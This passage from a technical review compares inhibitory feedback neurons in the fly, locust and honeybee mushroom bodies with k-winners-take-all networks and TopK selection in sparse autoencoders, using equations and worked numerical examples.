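Prisco and colleagues also question whether the inhibition is purely feedback. In the calyx, the APL neuron responded more strongly to 3-octanol than to 4-methylcyclohexanol, even though the Kenyon cells' claws responded similarly to both. If Kenyon cells alone drove the APL neuron, its responses should have been similar too. The researchers propose that projection neurons also excite it directly, which would let inhibition grow with the input without any rise in the Kenyon cells' output. The wiring allows this, since 126 of the 136 projection neurons that reach the main calyx in the connectome both send synapses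 to the APL neuron and receive synapses from it.

The APL neuron stopped responding to odors when Lin and colleagues blocked the Kenyon cells' output, which counts against this proposal. A direct route from the projection neurons would have to be too weak to excite the APL neuron noticeably by itself. Alternatively, 3-octanol may have made the Kenyon cells fire more spikes than 4-methylcyclohexanol did, a difference that calcium signals in the claws might not reveal.

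### How far a signal travels inside the APL neuron

The second claim, that inhibition is global, requires activity in one part of the APL neuron to spread to the rest. Amin, Apostolopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body*, tested this by giving the neuron a channel that opens in response to ATP. They puffed ATP onto one end of the neuron and recorded calcium along its length. A puff at the tip of the vertical lobe strongly activated the neuron there but had no detectable effect in the calyx, about 250 to 300 micrometers away. Likewise, a puff in the calyx did not activate the neuron in the lobe.

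Activity could also fail to cross much smaller gaps. When Amin and colleagues activated only the α′β′ Kenyon cells, the APL neuron responded in the α′ lobe but not in the neighboring α lobe, even where its fibers in the two lobes were only 2 to 3 micrometers apart. The fibers there mostly run parallel without crossing between the lobes, so a signal would have to travel much farther through the neuron to get from one lobe to the other.

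Stimuli that a fly might meet also produced local responses. Electric shock activated the APL neuron most strongly at the tip of the vertical lobe, whereas the odor isoamyl acetate produced a different pattern along the lobes.

To measure the decline more finely, Amin and colleagues divided the mushroom body into segments 20 micrometers long. After a puff at the tip of the vertical lobe, the calcium signal became undetectable within about 100 micrometers. For a signal that spreads passively, the standard description is

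$$V(x)=V_0\,e^{-x/\lambda},$$

where $V_0$ is the signal at its source, $x$ is the distance from it, and $\lambda$ is the space constant, the distance over which the signal falls to 37%. Amin and colleagues simulated the puffs on the APL neuron's shape as traced in a connectome, which has about 80 millimeters of fiber. A space constant of 50 micrometers fit the recordings best. With 25 micrometers, the simulated activity spread too little, and with 75 it spread too far. At 50 micrometers, 14% of the signal remains after 100 micrometers and less than 1% after 250.

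The ATP spread tens of micrometers from the pipette. To allow for this, the researchers added a red dye to the puff and tracked its spread. ATP molecules are lighter than the dye and probably travel farther, so the true space constant may be shorter than 50 micrometers.

A more serious worry is that calcium imaging could miss a small voltage change that still releases GABA. Amin and colleagues therefore compared activating the APL neuron with puffing GABA directly onto the Kenyon cells. If the neuron released GABA far beyond its visible activity, activating it should have inhibited the Kenyon cells over a wider area than the puffed GABA did. The two patterns of inhibition were about the same.

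In both cases, inhibition of the Kenyon cells was strongest near the puff, but weaker inhibition extended beyond the active part of the APL neuron, sometimes for more than 200 micrometers. Amin and colleagues speculate that active Kenyon cells normally excite one another's axons, so inhibiting them in one place reduces activity elsewhere.

The effect of inhibition also depends on where it acts. When Amin and colleagues applied GABA in the calyx, it stopped Kenyon cells from firing and so suppressed their activity throughout the lobes. Inhibition in a lobe had a more local effect, so different compartments could receive different amounts. The inhibition that determines which Kenyon cells fire therefore acts mainly in the calyx. Kenyon cells have synapses onto the APL neuron on their dendrites in the calyx as well as on their axons, so the feedback loop can work within the calyx without any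 signal returning through the APL neuron from the lobes.

Even within the calyx, the APL neuron responds unevenly. Prisco and colleagues tested three odors whose projection neurons have endings in known places. Pentyl acetate activates endings mainly at the back of the calyx, and methyl palmitate and farnesol activate endings toward the front. Relative to its response to methyl palmitate, the APL neuron's response to pentyl acetate was larger at the back than at the front, while its response to farnesol was more even throughout.

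The locust's GGN appears to carry signals farther than the APL neuron does. In Ray and colleagues' electrical model, a voltage change in the lobes remained large enough to affect the calyx. Some of this difference may come from the thickness of the neurons' fibers, because the space constant grows with the square root of thickness. Parts of GGN are almost 20 micrometers thick, while the APL neuron's fibers average about 0.5 micrometers. If their membranes and interiors had the same electrical properties, a fiber 40 times as thick would have a space constant about six times as long.

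But the GGN model also assumed electrical properties that favor spread much more than those that fit the APL neuron, and nobody had measured these properties directly in either cell. The comparison is also between modeled voltage and measured calcium, so it is less certain than the evidence for local activity in the fly.

### Self-inhibition and all-to-all inhibition

If activity in the APL neuron stays local, a Kenyon cell should inhibit some cells more than others, depending on where their synapses lie. Amin and colleagues estimated these differences from a connectome containing 1,927 Kenyon cells. On average, each cell had about 53 synapses onto the APL neuron and received about 50 from it. They scored how strongly cell $j$ should inhibit cell $k$ as

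$$S(j,k)=\sum_x\sum_y e^{-d(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $x$ runs over the synapses from cell $j$ onto the APL neuron, $y$ runs over the synapses from the APL neuron onto cell $k$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between them along the APL neuron's fibers. With a space constant of 50 micrometers, a pair of synapses 10 micrometers apart counts for 0.82, and a pair 100 micrometers apart counts for 0.14.

By this score, a typical Kenyon cell inhibits itself about 40% more than it inhibits the average other Kenyon cell, because a cell's synapses to and from the APL neuron tend to lie close together. The imbalance disappeared when Amin and colleagues shuffled which synapses belonged to which Kenyon cell, and also when they made the space constant infinite, so that distance no longer mattered. It remained when they counted only the APL neuron's synapses in the calyx.

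The 40% figure is a prediction from a model that ignores branching, differences in synaptic strength and how inhibition develops over time. Amin and colleagues point to earlier recordings in which an individual Kenyon cell could inhibit itself, and in which some Kenyon cells inhibited others unequally. Those recordings support the kind of effect the model predicts, but not its size.

The prediction seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' conclusion that all Kenyon cells contribute to a shared inhibition. Amin and colleagues, who include Lin, reply that a cell can preferentially inhibit itself and still be inhibited by the others. If all 2,000 cells were equally active, and a cell's own contribution counted for 1.4 while each other cell's counted for 1, its own share of the inhibition it receives would be about 0.07%. During an odor that activates 5% of the cells, an active cell's own share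 would still be only about 1.4%.

The same reasoning applies to the experiment in which blocking the output of the γ cells did not increase their odor responses. Amin and colleagues argue that the rest of the population still inhibited the γ cells enough to prevent an increase. This requires the classes to share inhibition somewhere. The α and α′ lobes showed little sign of sharing it, so the calyx is a more likely place.

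Inhibition from a cell's neighbors could also approximate global inhibition if the neighbors were a representative sample of the whole population. Olsen and colleagues found something similar in the antennal lobe. They modeled inhibition as depending on all receptor types, but versions of the model that used only some types could also fit the data, because the types tend to respond together.

Some inhibition in the antennal lobe appears to be local. *Nonspiking Interneurons in the Drosophila Antennal Lobe Exhibit Spatially Restricted Activity* reports that the active area grew with odor concentration in one of three genetically labeled groups of inhibitory neurons, while the pattern stayed the same in the other two. In the calyx, a neighborhood may be a less reliable sample of the population, because some odors activate projection neurons whose endings lie close together.

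Inhibition from the whole population depends on how strongly an odor excites all the cells together, and Amin and colleagues' analysis indicates that it is better than self-inhibition at making the codes for different odors distinct. A cell that inhibits itself mostly reduces its own response, much as if its threshold rose with its input. Amin and colleagues suggest that the extra self-inhibition may be useful for the APL neuron's other role, limiting learning, and that local activity would let the neuron adjust learning separately in different compartments.

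### Many feedback neurons in the honeybee

The honeybee divides this inhibition among many cells. Its Kenyon cells connect to about 110 GABA-releasing neurons called A3 neurons. Zwaka, Bartels and colleagues (2018) divide these into two types in *Neural Organization of A3 Mushroom Body Extrinsic Neurons in the Honeybee Brain*. About half carry signals from the lobes back to the calyx and so resemble GGN. The rest branch only in the lobes and the tract leading to them, so they can't directly inhibit the Kenyon cells' dendrites.

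Zwaka and colleagues injected dye into A3 neurons and traced their shapes under a microscope. They examined 31 neurons, nine of which they had stained individually. The bee's calyx has three concentric regions, the lip, the collar and the basal ring, and the Kenyon cells that process odors have their dendrites in the lip. Each feedback neuron branched in only one region.

Zwaka and colleagues found that many feedback neurons cover only part of their region, whereas earlier work had suggested that each one fills its whole region evenly. In the lip, some branched throughout, some left a narrow rim empty, and others reached only parts of the rim. Two Kenyon cells in different parts of the lip may therefore receive feedback from partly different sets of neurons.

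The bee's A3 neurons also fire spikes, which can carry a signal along a neuron without fading. Inhibition could therefore be local in both the bee and the fly, but for different reasons. The fly's single APL neuron reaches every part of the mushroom body, but its activity fades with distance, whereas a signal in the bee may travel throughout an A3 neuron that reaches only part of the calyx.

Zwaka and colleagues studied the neurons' anatomy and did not measure how much inhibition each one delivers. Froese and colleagues blocked GABA receptors throughout the brain, so their experiment can't show which of the bee's inhibitory neurons limit its responses to strong odors.

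## From one inhibitory neuron to k-winners-take-all

In the fly and the bee, inhibition probably reaches some Kenyon cells more than others. The connection to TopK is easiest to derive for an idealized circuit in which inhibition is uniform. Let unit $i$ receive input $u_i$, let all units have the same threshold $t$, and let one inhibitory neuron add up their outputs and subtract $g$ times the total from every unit's input. The circuit settles where

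$$y_i=\max(0,\;u_i-t-gS),\qquad S=\sum_j y_j.$$

Only one set of outputs satisfies this. If $S$ were larger, every active unit would respond less and the sum of the outputs would fall, so $S$ can equal that sum at only one value.

All units share the same cutoff, $\theta=t+gS$, and a unit is active only if its input exceeds it. If a unit is active, every unit with a larger input must be active too. The active units are therefore always the $k$ most strongly driven ones, for some $k$. Adding up their outputs gives

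$$S=\frac{U_k-kt}{1+gk},\qquad \theta=\frac{t+gU_k}{1+gk},$$

where $U_k$ is the sum of the $k$ largest inputs. The right $k$ is the one for which the $k$th largest input lies above $\theta$ and the next largest does not.

TopK has the same form as the inhibitory loop. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as a cutoff at the $k$th largest value. With a fixed threshold, the number of active units $k$ varies, while TopK keeps $k$ constant by moving the cutoff. In the inhibitory loop both vary, because the cutoff rises with the units' total activity but not always by enough to keep $k$ constant.

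### A worked example

The table compares five units with inputs of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to the same units with all inputs halved or doubled. It gives the number of active units and, in parentheses, the cutoff.

| | Inputs halved | Original inputs | Inputs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only ($t=3$, $g=0$) | 2 (3) | 4 (3) | 5 (3) |
| Threshold and loop ($t=3$, $g=0.5$) | 2 (3.75) | 2 (6) | 3 (10.8) |
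| Loop only ($t=0$, $g=0.5$) | 3 (2.4) | 3 (4.8) | 3 (9.6) |
| TopK with $k=3$ | 3 (3) | 3 (6) | 3 (12) |

For the original inputs with both a threshold and a loop, trying $k=2$ gives a cutoff of $(3+0.5\times18)/(1+0.5\times2)=6$. The two strongest units respond with 4 and 2, and the third stays silent because its input equals the cutoff. The responses total 6, and adding half of that to the threshold of 3 gives the same cutoff of 6.

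With a threshold of zero, the count stays at three each time every input doubles, because doubling every output solves the equation again and the cutoff doubles too, so the same units pass. Total activity still grows, from 4.8 to 9.6 to 19.2, because suppressing stronger inputs takes more inhibition, and the units' own activity is its only source. This kind of loop can keep the active fraction constant but not the total number of spikes.

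With a positive threshold, doubling the inputs has the same effect on the count as halving the threshold. As the inputs grow, the threshold matters less, and the count rises to its value at a threshold of zero. In the example, it never exceeds three. Without the loop, strong enough inputs would push every unit past a fixed threshold.

Kenyon cells have high thresholds, so they should behave like the second row of the table. To estimate how large the effect might be, we can model a large population whose inputs follow a bell curve around zero. We set the threshold and gain so that 10% of the units are active with inhibition and 20% without it, the values Bergmann and colleagues assume in their model of the fly. For comparison, we set the threshold without a loop so that 10% of the units are active on the original inputs.

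| | Inputs halved | Original inputs | Inputs doubled | Limit for very strong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 0.5% | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| Threshold and loop | 3.5% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| TopK | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Over this fourfold range of inputs, the active fraction changes about fiftyfold with a threshold alone and fourfold with the loop. Signals from real odors differ less by the time they reach the Kenyon cells. In this calculation, the 1.3-fold difference between Lin and colleagues' two odors raises the active fraction from 10% to 12% with the loop and to 16% without it. An experiment would need precise counts of active cells to detect the rise from 10% to 12%.

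### What the count depends on

The number of units the loop leaves active also depends on the inputs' relative sizes. With $t=0$ and $g=0.5$, inputs of 10, 9.5, 9, 8.5 and 8 leave all five units active, while inputs of 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 leave only one. TopK with $k=3$ would keep three in both cases. An odor that drives many Kenyon cells about equally should therefore activate more of them than an odor that drives a few cells much harder than the rest.

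A higher gain lowers the number of active units but doesn't fix it at a chosen value. For the original five inputs with $t=0$, all five units are active if $g$ is below 0.1, four if it is between 0.1 and 0.33, three up to 1, two up to 4, and one beyond that. Different inputs would change all these boundaries.

While $k$ units are active, the loop gain is $gk$, so a small addition to every input raises their total output by only $1/(1+gk)$ of what it would without inhibition. Removing the inhibition has a larger effect than the loop gain implies, because it also lets silent units respond. For the original inputs with $t=3$ and $g=0.5$, the loop gain is 1, so total activity would double if no other units responded. Instead it rises from 6 to 16, because two more units become active.

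The loop gain of 2 calculated earlier for the fly is probably too high because it leaves out this recruitment. In the bell-curve population, the gain is only about 0.9, yet removing inhibition multiplies total activity by 2.4, which is within the range measured in flies.

The loop also shrinks the surviving outputs. With $k=3$, TopK passes on 10, 8 and 6 unchanged. The loop with $t=0$ and $g=0.5$ picks the same three units but subtracts the cutoff of 4.8 from each, leaving 5.2, 3.2 and 1.2. The L1 penalty in the baseline sparse autoencoder similarly shrinks active latents, but by a fixed amount, while the loop subtracts more when the inputs are stronger.

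### Holding the count at exactly k

If inhibition depended only on how many units were active, it could not keep exactly $k$ units active for every stimulus. Those $k$ units would always produce the same inhibition, which would have to lie between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest inputs. Doubling the inputs doubles both limits, so no single value always works. Inhibition proportional to summed activity grows with the inputs, but the number of active units still depends on how the inputs are distributed.

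An inhibitory signal $z$ can hold the count at $k$ for any inputs if it keeps changing for as long as the count is wrong:

$$\varepsilon\frac{dz}{dt}=m-k,$$

where $m$ is the number of units whose input exceeds $z$, $dz/dt$ is the rate of change over time, and $\varepsilon$ sets the speed. When too many units are active, $z$ rises; when too few are, it falls. It stops only when exactly $k$ remain. Engineers call this integral control because the signal accumulates the error over time, and they call feedback that depends only on the present level proportional control.

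Wang (2010), in *Analysis and Design of a k-Winners-Take-All Model With a Single State Variable*, proved that such a network always settles within a finite time. Guo and Wang (2011), in *Information Retrieval from Large Data Sets via Multiple-winners-take-all*, describe a version that adds $\beta(m-k)$ to $z$ at each step. With the five original inputs, $k=2$, $\beta=0.5$ and $z$ starting at 0, all five units are active, three too many, so $z$ rises to 1.5. It then rises through 3, 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 to 6, where only the units with inputs of 10 and 8 remain active and $z$ stops changing. With doubled inputs, $z$ rises to 12 and leaves the same two units active.

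Larger steps can prevent the network from settling. With $\beta=5$, $z$ goes from 0 to 15, 5, 10 and back to 0, and the number of active units cycles through five, none, three and none. To be safe, according to Guo and Wang, $\beta$ should not exceed the smallest difference between any two inputs. Each surplus unit then moves $z$ by no more than one gap between inputs, so $z$ can't jump past the range where the count is right. If some inputs are nearly equal, they suggest reducing $\beta$ gradually. They used the network to pick the 10 highest-ranked of 34,279 Wikipedia pages.

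Signal $z$ also has a meaning in optimization. *Two k-winners-take-all networks with discontinuous activation functions* (2008) converts the selection of the $k$ largest inputs into equivalent linear and quadratic programs, which are standard kinds of optimization problem. In a linear version, each unit gets a share $x_i$ between 0 and 1, the shares must add up to $k$, and the goal is to maximize $\sum_i u_ix_i$. The variable $z$ acts as a price per share, which rises when demand exceeds $k$ and falls when demand is too low. The proportional loop solves a softer problem. It minimizes

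$$\tfrac12\sum_i\bigl(y_i-(u_i-t)\bigr)^2+\tfrac g2\Bigl(\sum_i y_i\Bigr)^2$$

over outputs that can't be negative. TopK puts a hard limit on the number of active units, whereas the loop puts a cost on their total activity.

Integral control fixes $k$ only if it adjusts $z$ according to the number of active units. If it instead adjusted $z$ until the summed output reached a target, total activity would stay constant and the number of active units would fall as the inputs grew. With a target of 6, the five inputs leave three units active when halved, two at their original size, and one when multiplied by four. The locust GGN probably responds to something closer to summed output than to the number of active units.

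An ordinary neuron is also a poor integrator because its membrane leaks. A simple description of the inhibitory neuron is

$$\tau\frac{dz}{dt}=-z+gS,$$

where $\tau$ is its time constant. The $-z$ term pulls the signal back down, so $z$ settles at $gS$, which is the proportional loop again. To act as an integrator, the neuron would have to keep its voltage where it was once the count was right, without any further error to hold it there.

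Recordings from GGN look more like the leaky case. Papadopoulou compared GGN's voltage with the strength of the mushroom body's oscillation during single odor presentations, and the two rose and fell together. A slower integrating process could still exist elsewhere in the circuit, and the oscillation reflects the Kenyon cells' input better than it reflects how many of them fire. But the finding doesn't suggest that GGN keeps adjusting until a fixed number of cells is active.

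### Exact selection without a separate integrator

*On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988) describes a network that selects exactly $K$ winners by storing the result in the competing units themselves. It has $N$ units whose outputs range from −1 to +1. Every unit inhibits every other equally, and all receive the same external input, $2K-N$. The numbers being compared only set the units' starting states.

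When $K$ of the $N$ outputs are at +1 and the rest are at −1, they add up to $2K-N$. If the actual sum is higher, too many units are on, and if it is lower, too few are. At a stable state the sum must differ from $2K-N$ by less than 2. Switching one unit changes the sum by 2, so exactly $K$ units must be on. The proof requires the outputs to switch steeply between their two extremes and the units to stay in the same order. The order is preserved because two units that became equal would stay equal, so neither can overtake the other. Starting from 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1 with $K=2$, the first and third units end up positive.

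Majani and colleagues point out that a single node can replace the connections between every pair of units. The node adds up all the outputs and sends the negated sum back to every unit, which works as long as each unit also excites itself. Apart from the self-excitation, this is close to the wiring of the APL neuron. The winners all end up equal, so the final state shows which values were largest but not how large they were. By contrast, TopK keeps the winning values, and Kenyon cells can respond more or less strongly.

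Several winners can coexist in this network because each output has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, strong self-excitation leaves only one winner. If a unit adds $a$ times its own output to its input, and $a$ is greater than 1, any small lead over another active unit grows until the other falls silent. *Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits* (2011) proves that two units can't remain stably active together under this condition. It also shows that several inhibitory units with identical activity can be merged into one without changing the network's behavior. The honeybee's many feedback neurons could be merged this way only if they all responded alike, which is unlikely where they cover different parts of the calyx.

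### Selecting winners with spikes

Selecting even a single winner takes many simple threshold units. Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, studied circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise. Without feedback connections, such a circuit needs at least $n(n-1)/2+n$ gates to find the largest of $n$ numbers, essentially because it has to compare every pair. For 2,000 inputs, that is 2,001,000 gates. A circuit with feedback can use fewer gates, but it needs more time. If the number of gates grows only in proportion to $n$, the time must grow at least that fast.

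The bound applies to gates with all-or-none outputs, so it need not hold for a neuron with a graded voltage. Wang's network replaces all the pairwise comparisons with one continuous variable. The APL neuron and GGN, which don't spike, could do something similar, at least within the area their signals reach.

Maass also proved that a single k-winners-take-all gate, applied to weighted sums with only positive weights, can compute any yes-or-no function of binary inputs, so competition can replace ordinary inhibition. The mushroom body's mix of excitatory inputs and shared inhibition resembles this arrangement. But the proof assumes a designer who can choose the weights and use as many sums as the function requires, while the fly's wiring is mostly random.

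Selection is harder when units are noisy. Lynch, Musco and Parter (2019), in *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, consider units that fire at random, with a probability that depends on their input. All inputs are equally strong, and the network has to settle on a single winner. Their solution uses two inhibitory neurons. Both fire when two or more units are active, which makes some of those units drop out at random. When only one unit is left, only one inhibitory neuron keeps firing. This is enough to keep the other units silent, but the winner stays active because it excites itself.

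The expected time grows with the logarithm of the number of units. If half of the active units dropped out at each step, 2,000 would shrink to one in about 11 steps. Lynch and colleagues prove that a single inhibitory neuron isn't enough, because it would have to silence the other units without silencing the eventual winner. Adding more inhibitory neurons makes the network faster. *Computational Tradeoffs in Biological Neural Networks* (2016) describes a network whose expected time doesn't depend on the number of units. It uses about $\log n$ inhibitory neurons for $n$ units, and more of them fire when more units are active.

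In these proofs, an inhibitory neuron either fires or doesn't at each step, so it can deliver only two levels of inhibition. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to the APL neuron, which can inhibit strongly when many Kenyon cells are active and weakly when few are. The networks in the proofs also break a tie among equal inputs, whereas the mushroom body has to find the strongest of many unequal ones.

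Su, Chang and Lynch (2019), in *Spike-Based Winner-Take-All Computation*, study that second problem. Each of $n$ inputs produces random spikes at its own rate, and the circuit has to identify the $k$ inputs with the highest rates. No circuit can do this instantly, since the rates only become apparent as spikes accumulate. To keep the chance of error below $\delta$, any circuit needs a time of at least

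$$\bigl((1-\delta)\log_2(k(n-k)+1)-1\bigr)\,T,$$

where $T$ depends on how hard it is to distinguish the possible rates. Choosing 100 of 2,000 inputs with at most a 10% chance of error takes at least $14.8\,T$. Choosing 2,500 of 50,000, the same share of a population the size of the locust's, takes at least $23.1\,T$, so a population 25 times as large needs only about 1.6 times as long.

The larger obstacle is $T$, because halving the difference between two similar firing rates roughly quadruples the time needed to tell them apart. Among thousands of Kenyon cells, the inputs on either side of the cutoff are probably very close, so an exact choice could take far longer than an odor lasts. An approximate choice is much faster, but it will select different cells near the cutoff from one trial to the next. Some of the unreliable cells that Srinivasan and colleagues found may be near the cutoff.

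Su and colleagues also designed a circuit whose decision time grows no faster than the minimum possible time. Each output neuron accumulates evidence from its input until it reaches a threshold. The number of output neurons spiking together increases until it reaches $k$, and their combined spikes then suppress all the others for a while. This circuit also needs a mechanism that responds specifically when the count reaches $k$.

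A circuit can also use timing to select winners. The network in *K-Winners-Take-All Computation with Neural Oscillators* builds on a circuit in which one global inhibitory neuron charges quickly whenever any other neuron spikes, then discharges slowly. As the inhibition fades, the neuron with the largest input reaches its threshold first, and its spike recharges the inhibitory neuron before any competitor can fire. That circuit finds the largest input within two cycles. Its cutoff in effect falls until the first winner appears, whereas the cutoff in the loop at the start of this section rises with the activity of all the winners.

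### Inhibition that divides

The equations so far subtract inhibition from each unit's input. Inhibition can also act by division, as it may when GABA shunts current out of a cell. Its effect on the number of active units then depends on whether the division comes before or after the threshold.

If inhibition scales down a response that has already crossed the threshold, then

$$y_i=\frac{\max(0,u_i-t)}{1+gS}.$$

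Dividing a positive number never makes it zero, so division after the threshold silences no unit. With $t=3$, two, four and five units are active when the five inputs are halved, unchanged and doubled, the same counts as without inhibition. If the division comes first, a unit is active when $u_i/(1+gS)$ exceeds $t$. The strongest units still win, and with $g=0.5$ the counts are one, two and three. But the total output, which drives the division, grows only with about the square root of the input, so the cutoff rises too slowly to limit the number of active units when inputs are very strong. If the inputs are 30 times as large, all five units respond.

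Dividing by the total *input* can keep the number of active units steady. Once the inputs are strong, doubling them all leaves each unit's share of the total unchanged, so the same units exceed a fixed threshold. The antennal lobe's divisive normalization works roughly this way, and Gao and colleagues do something similar when they rescale each activation vector to length one. With either operation, the number of active units still depends on the threshold and on how evenly the inputs are distributed.

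### Delay and oscillation

The formulas for $S$ and $\theta$ describe the final state of the loop, but a loop with slow feedback may never reach it. Suppose inhibition at each step depends on the activity one step earlier, with $t=0$ and $g=0.5$. The original inputs first produce a total output of 30, so inhibition at the next step is 15. That silences every unit, so the following step has no inhibition and the total returns to 30. The population alternates between all five units active and none active instead of settling at three.

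A slow-responding inhibitory neuron can prevent this. If the inhibition moves only a quarter of the way toward its new value at each step, it goes from 0 to 3.75, then 4.44, then 4.66, and approaches the correct value of 4.8. The number of active units falls from five to four to three and stays there.

In the continuous version, the inhibitory neuron has time constant $\tau$ and receives the units' activity after a delay $d$. If the loop gain $G=gk$ is 1 or less, any oscillation dies out however long the delay. Above 1, sustained oscillation begins when

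$$\frac{d}{\tau}>\frac{\pi-\arctan\sqrt{G^2-1}}{\sqrt{G^2-1}}.$$

For a gain of 2, the loop becomes unstable only if the delay exceeds about 1.2 time constants. The bell-curve population has a gain of about 0.9 on the original inputs and 1.3 when they double, because more units are then active. At a gain of 1.3, the delay would have to exceed nearly three time constants. By this estimate, the fly's loop should be stable unless its feedback is slow, but the formula leaves out spikes, which can make many cells fire together. Such synchrony may have caused the bursts in Ray and colleagues' locust model.

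### Extra self-inhibition and uneven inhibition

The equation can also include the extra self-inhibition that Amin and colleagues predict for Kenyon cells. If its strength is $s$, then

$$y_i=\frac{\max(0,u_i-t-gS)}{1+s},\qquad \theta=t+\frac{g(U_k-kt)}{1+s+gk}.$$

All units still share one cutoff, so those with the strongest inputs are still the active ones. But the active units respond less, so every unit receives less inhibition and more units pass the cutoff. With $t=0$, $g=0.5$ and $s=1$, the original inputs activate four units instead of three.

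In the fly, the effect on the count should be tiny. Self-inhibition 40% stronger than the inhibition of other cells means $s=0.4g$, which adds no more to the denominator than 0.4 of an extra active cell would. With 100 or 200 cells active, this barely changes the cutoff.

A unit also can't silence itself through inhibition driven by its own output, because the inhibition stops when the output does. Amin and colleagues point out, however, that a Kenyon cell might inhibit itself before it fires, if activity too weak to cause a spike can excite the APL neuron through the synapses on the cell's dendrites. This self-inhibition could keep some cells below their thresholds and make the codes for different odors less alike.

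Uneven inhibition between units has a more serious effect, because it can change which inputs rank highest among the active units. Suppose the units with inputs 10, 8 and 6 inhibit only one another, and so do the units with inputs 4 and 2. With $t=0$ and $g=1$, the stronger group has a cutoff of 6, which leaves two units active, and the weaker group has a cutoff of 2, which leaves one. The unit with an input of 4 is therefore active while the unit with an input of 6 is silent, which cannot happen with TopK. Unequal thresholds also break the ordering by input, unless units are ranked by how far their input exceeds their own threshold.

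Because activity in the APL neuron fades with distance, its inhibition probably lies between these two groups and the uniform case.

### Inhibition weighted by overlap

Activating the right number of units doesn't guarantee that different stimuli will activate different ones. *Disorder and the neural representation of complex odors* (2017) handles these two problems separately in a model where each Kenyon cell receives eight random inputs. The model sets the cells' threshold so that a chosen fraction is active. Before applying the threshold, it makes the responses to different odors more distinct by removing from each one the component along the average response to all odors. The paper suggests that the APL neuron could supply the global inhibition this step requires.

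A cutoff alone does little to separate odors without good inputs. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) simulated the fly's nervous system from its wiring, using predicted transmitters that wrongly made the APL neuron excitatory. Each of two odors activated 68% of the Kenyon cells. Even among the 5% most active cells, which a k-winners-take-all rule would select, the overlap between the odors was 0.90. Silencing the labeled APL cell lowered the share of active Kenyon cells only to 61%, so the APL neuron's reversed sign explains only a small part of the excess activity. When the simulation treated every local neuron as inhibitory, only 1.4% of the Kenyon cells responded.

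Competition can itself make the selected units more distinct if units that respond to similar things inhibit each other more. The locally competitive algorithm, which Christopher Rozell and three colleagues published in 2008, works this way. It represents an input $x$ using a dictionary of directions $d_i$, all of length one. Each unit has an internal state $v_i$ that changes according to

$$\tau\frac{dv_i}{dt}=d_i\cdot x-v_i-\sum_{j\ne i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,a_j.$$

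The first term measures how well the input matches the unit's direction. The output $a_j$ is zero until unit $j$'s state exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Above the threshold, in the version used here, the output equals the state minus $\lambda$. The inhibition from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is proportional to $d_i\cdot d_j$, the overlap of their directions, so units with perpendicular directions don't inhibit each other.

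Suppose three units have directions $d_1=(1,0,0)$, $d_2=(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $d_3=(0,0,1)$, and the input is $10d_1+5d_3$. Their matches to the input are 10, 8 and 5. Unit 2 matches well only because $d_2$ overlaps with $d_1$. TopK with $k=2$ keeps units 1 and 2 and misses $d_3$. Uniform inhibition can't keep units 1 and 3 without also keeping unit 2, whatever the gain, because it preserves the order of the matches.

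In the locally competitive algorithm with $\lambda=1$, unit 1 settles at an output of 9 and inhibits unit 2 by $0.8\times9=7.2$. That leaves unit 2 at 0.8, below the threshold. Unit 3 receives no inhibition and settles at 4. The active units are the two that actually make up the input, though both outputs are 1 too small. This shrinkage appears because the network minimizes

$$\tfrac12\Bigl\lVert x-\sum_i a_id_i\Bigr\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|,$$

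which is essentially the baseline sparse autoencoder's loss. The autoencoder learns weights that reduce this loss on average and then computes its latents in one step. The locally competitive algorithm works out the best outputs for each input separately, which takes many steps.

A TopK autoencoder can learn to avoid some of these mistakes. Its encoder weights can differ from the dictionary directions, so it could learn to compute unit 2's activation from the second coordinate alone, where $d_1$ contributes nothing. But when a dictionary has many more directions than the space has dimensions, the encoder can't cancel every overlap this way.

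Overlap-weighted inhibition can also require far more connections than a single shared inhibitory neuron. For 2,000 units, it could need a separate strength for each of 1,999,000 pairs, whereas the shared neuron needs only one connection from each unit and one back, or 4,000 in all. The two schemes are nearly equivalent if every pair of directions overlaps equally, because the sum in the locally competitive algorithm then becomes a constant times the total output of all the other units. This is the same as the uniform loop, except that no unit inhibits itself.

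Kenyon cells don't quite meet that condition. If each cell took its six inputs from different glomeruli, chosen at random from the fly's 51, two cells would share an average of 0.7 glomeruli, but about 45% of pairs would share none and a few would share several. The APL neuron could match its inhibition to these differences only if cells with similar inputs were also connected through it by stronger or closer synapses.

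## TopK in sparse autoencoders

A TopK layer selects the k largest latent activations without anything like an inhibitory neuron. This selection has a large effect on what a sparse autoencoder learns, because training adjusts only the latents selected for each input.

### One step of training

In the forward pass, the autoencoder subtracts the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the activation vector, computes every latent's value and keeps the k largest. It then rebuilds the vector from the dictionary columns of those k latents.

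Suppose the activation vector is (7, 4, 2) and the offset is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the offset leaves (6, 3, 1). Four latents have the dictionary columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and each latent's encoder weights equal its column, so their values are 6, 3, 1 and 2.6. With $k=2$, TopK keeps the first two, and the reconstruction is $6(1,0,0)+3(0,1,0)+(1,1,1)=(7,4,1)$, which matches the activation vector except that the third coordinate is too low by 1.

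The backward pass works out how a small change in each weight would change the squared error. Let $r=\hat{x}-x$ be the error, $d_i$ the dictionary column of latent $i$, and $w_i$ its encoder weights. For a latent that survived the selection, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d_i}=2z_i\,r,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}=2\,(r\cdot d_i)\,(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}}).$$

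A latent outside the top k has an activation of zero and a gradient of zero. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and a tiny change in its weights would not lift it into the top k unless it was tied at the cutoff.

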